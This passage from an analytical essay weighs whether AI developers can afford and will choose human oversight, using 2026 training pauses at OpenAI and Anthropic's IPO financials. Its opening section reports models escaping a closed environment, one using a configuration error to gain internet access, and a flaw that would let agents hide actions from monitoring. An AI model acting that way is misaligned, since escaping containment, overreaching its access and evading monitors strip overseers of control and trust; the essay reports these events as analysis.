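### Companies that paused anyway

The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both delayed some training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

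OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days, according to the company's figure in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The pause was short but not trivial, since it equaled more than a fifth of the typical seven weeks at the top of the index.

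During the pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to search for ways out. The agents found several, which the company says it fixed. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

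These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Kulveit and colleagues' claim, since two companies in a close race both slowed down. They are weaker evidence about lasting oversight. OpenAI stopped after its systems had escaped, when continuing could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so a purely profit-seeking company might have done the same. Pausing to repair a known fault also costs much less than having humans permanently approve what AI systems do.

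OpenAI's pause in training does not seem to have hurt its competitive position immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused. But OpenAI was then benefiting from a strong model it had already trained. Any damage from the pause would appear later, when the next model arrives late.

### Ability to pay and willingness to pay

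Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and they suggest that it could afford a good deal of oversight. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and, citing Bloomberg, an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion. Oversight that cost 2 percent of revenue would take $336 million of this, less than a fifth. The company also had $131 billion on hand.

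A firm that can afford human oversight may still choose not to pay for it. Giroud and Mueller's study of takeover laws showed that owners can force managers to cut costs that a firm could afford, at least where competition is weak. Anthropic has some protection from its owners because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that a special class of shares lets the founders largely control the company.

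That control protects oversight only if the founders want it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown. Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. A company that holds this view will tend to regard human involvement in research as a delay it must avoid, however much cash it has.

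Public shareholders could add to the pressure. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too cautious if OpenAI released a stronger model. The article also reports that Anthropic spends almost all its revenue on research and development, while Google spends up to 15 percent. Google can therefore support an unprofitable AI business from its other income for much longer. Diversification gives Google this advantage, but it would equally let Google finance a faster race.

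### Where profit rates describe AI developers badly

The research on profit persistence covers established companies, most of which have steady profits and decades of accounts. AI developers differ from them in ways that make λ and p* hard to apply.

Their reported profits can be almost meaningless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that investors could convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the company's rising value made them more valuable (The Indian Express). The operating loss was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue.

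Even operating results change too fast to reveal a long-run level. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.59 billion. Revenue in 2024 was $386 million. If the true λ were 0.5, an estimate from three years of data would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to distinguish fast convergence from none.

Total assets are a poor denominator too. Most of Anthropic's cash came from investors and has yet to earn anything. At the third quarter's pace, adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, less than 6 percent of the cash alone. That low ratio would be weak evidence of how profitable the company's models are. Research accounting also distorts total assets, because a developer that expenses the cost of training a model leaves a valuable asset out of its accounts.

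A loss-making developer pays for oversight with investors' money, so how long that money lasts can matter more than the developer's profit rate. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover losses at the 2025 level for about 16 years. But *The Indian Express* cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. Spread evenly, that is about $80 billion a year, and without new revenue the cash would last less than two years. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill may be lower.

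Market share is also hard to judge. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic in a year. But a company can buy from several developers, so this does not show Anthropic's share of their spending. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express, so a few buyers could quickly change its position.

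For a company that grows this fast, the largest cost of oversight may be lost revenue, which is not recorded as an expense. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter. If an 11-day pause delayed all of that growth by 11 days, quarterly revenue would be about 4 percent lower, a loss of roughly $700 million, which is about as much as the operating loss for the first half of the year. A short pause in training should cost much less, because customers would keep using the existing models, but the lost revenue would not appear as a cost of oversight in a study of profit rates.
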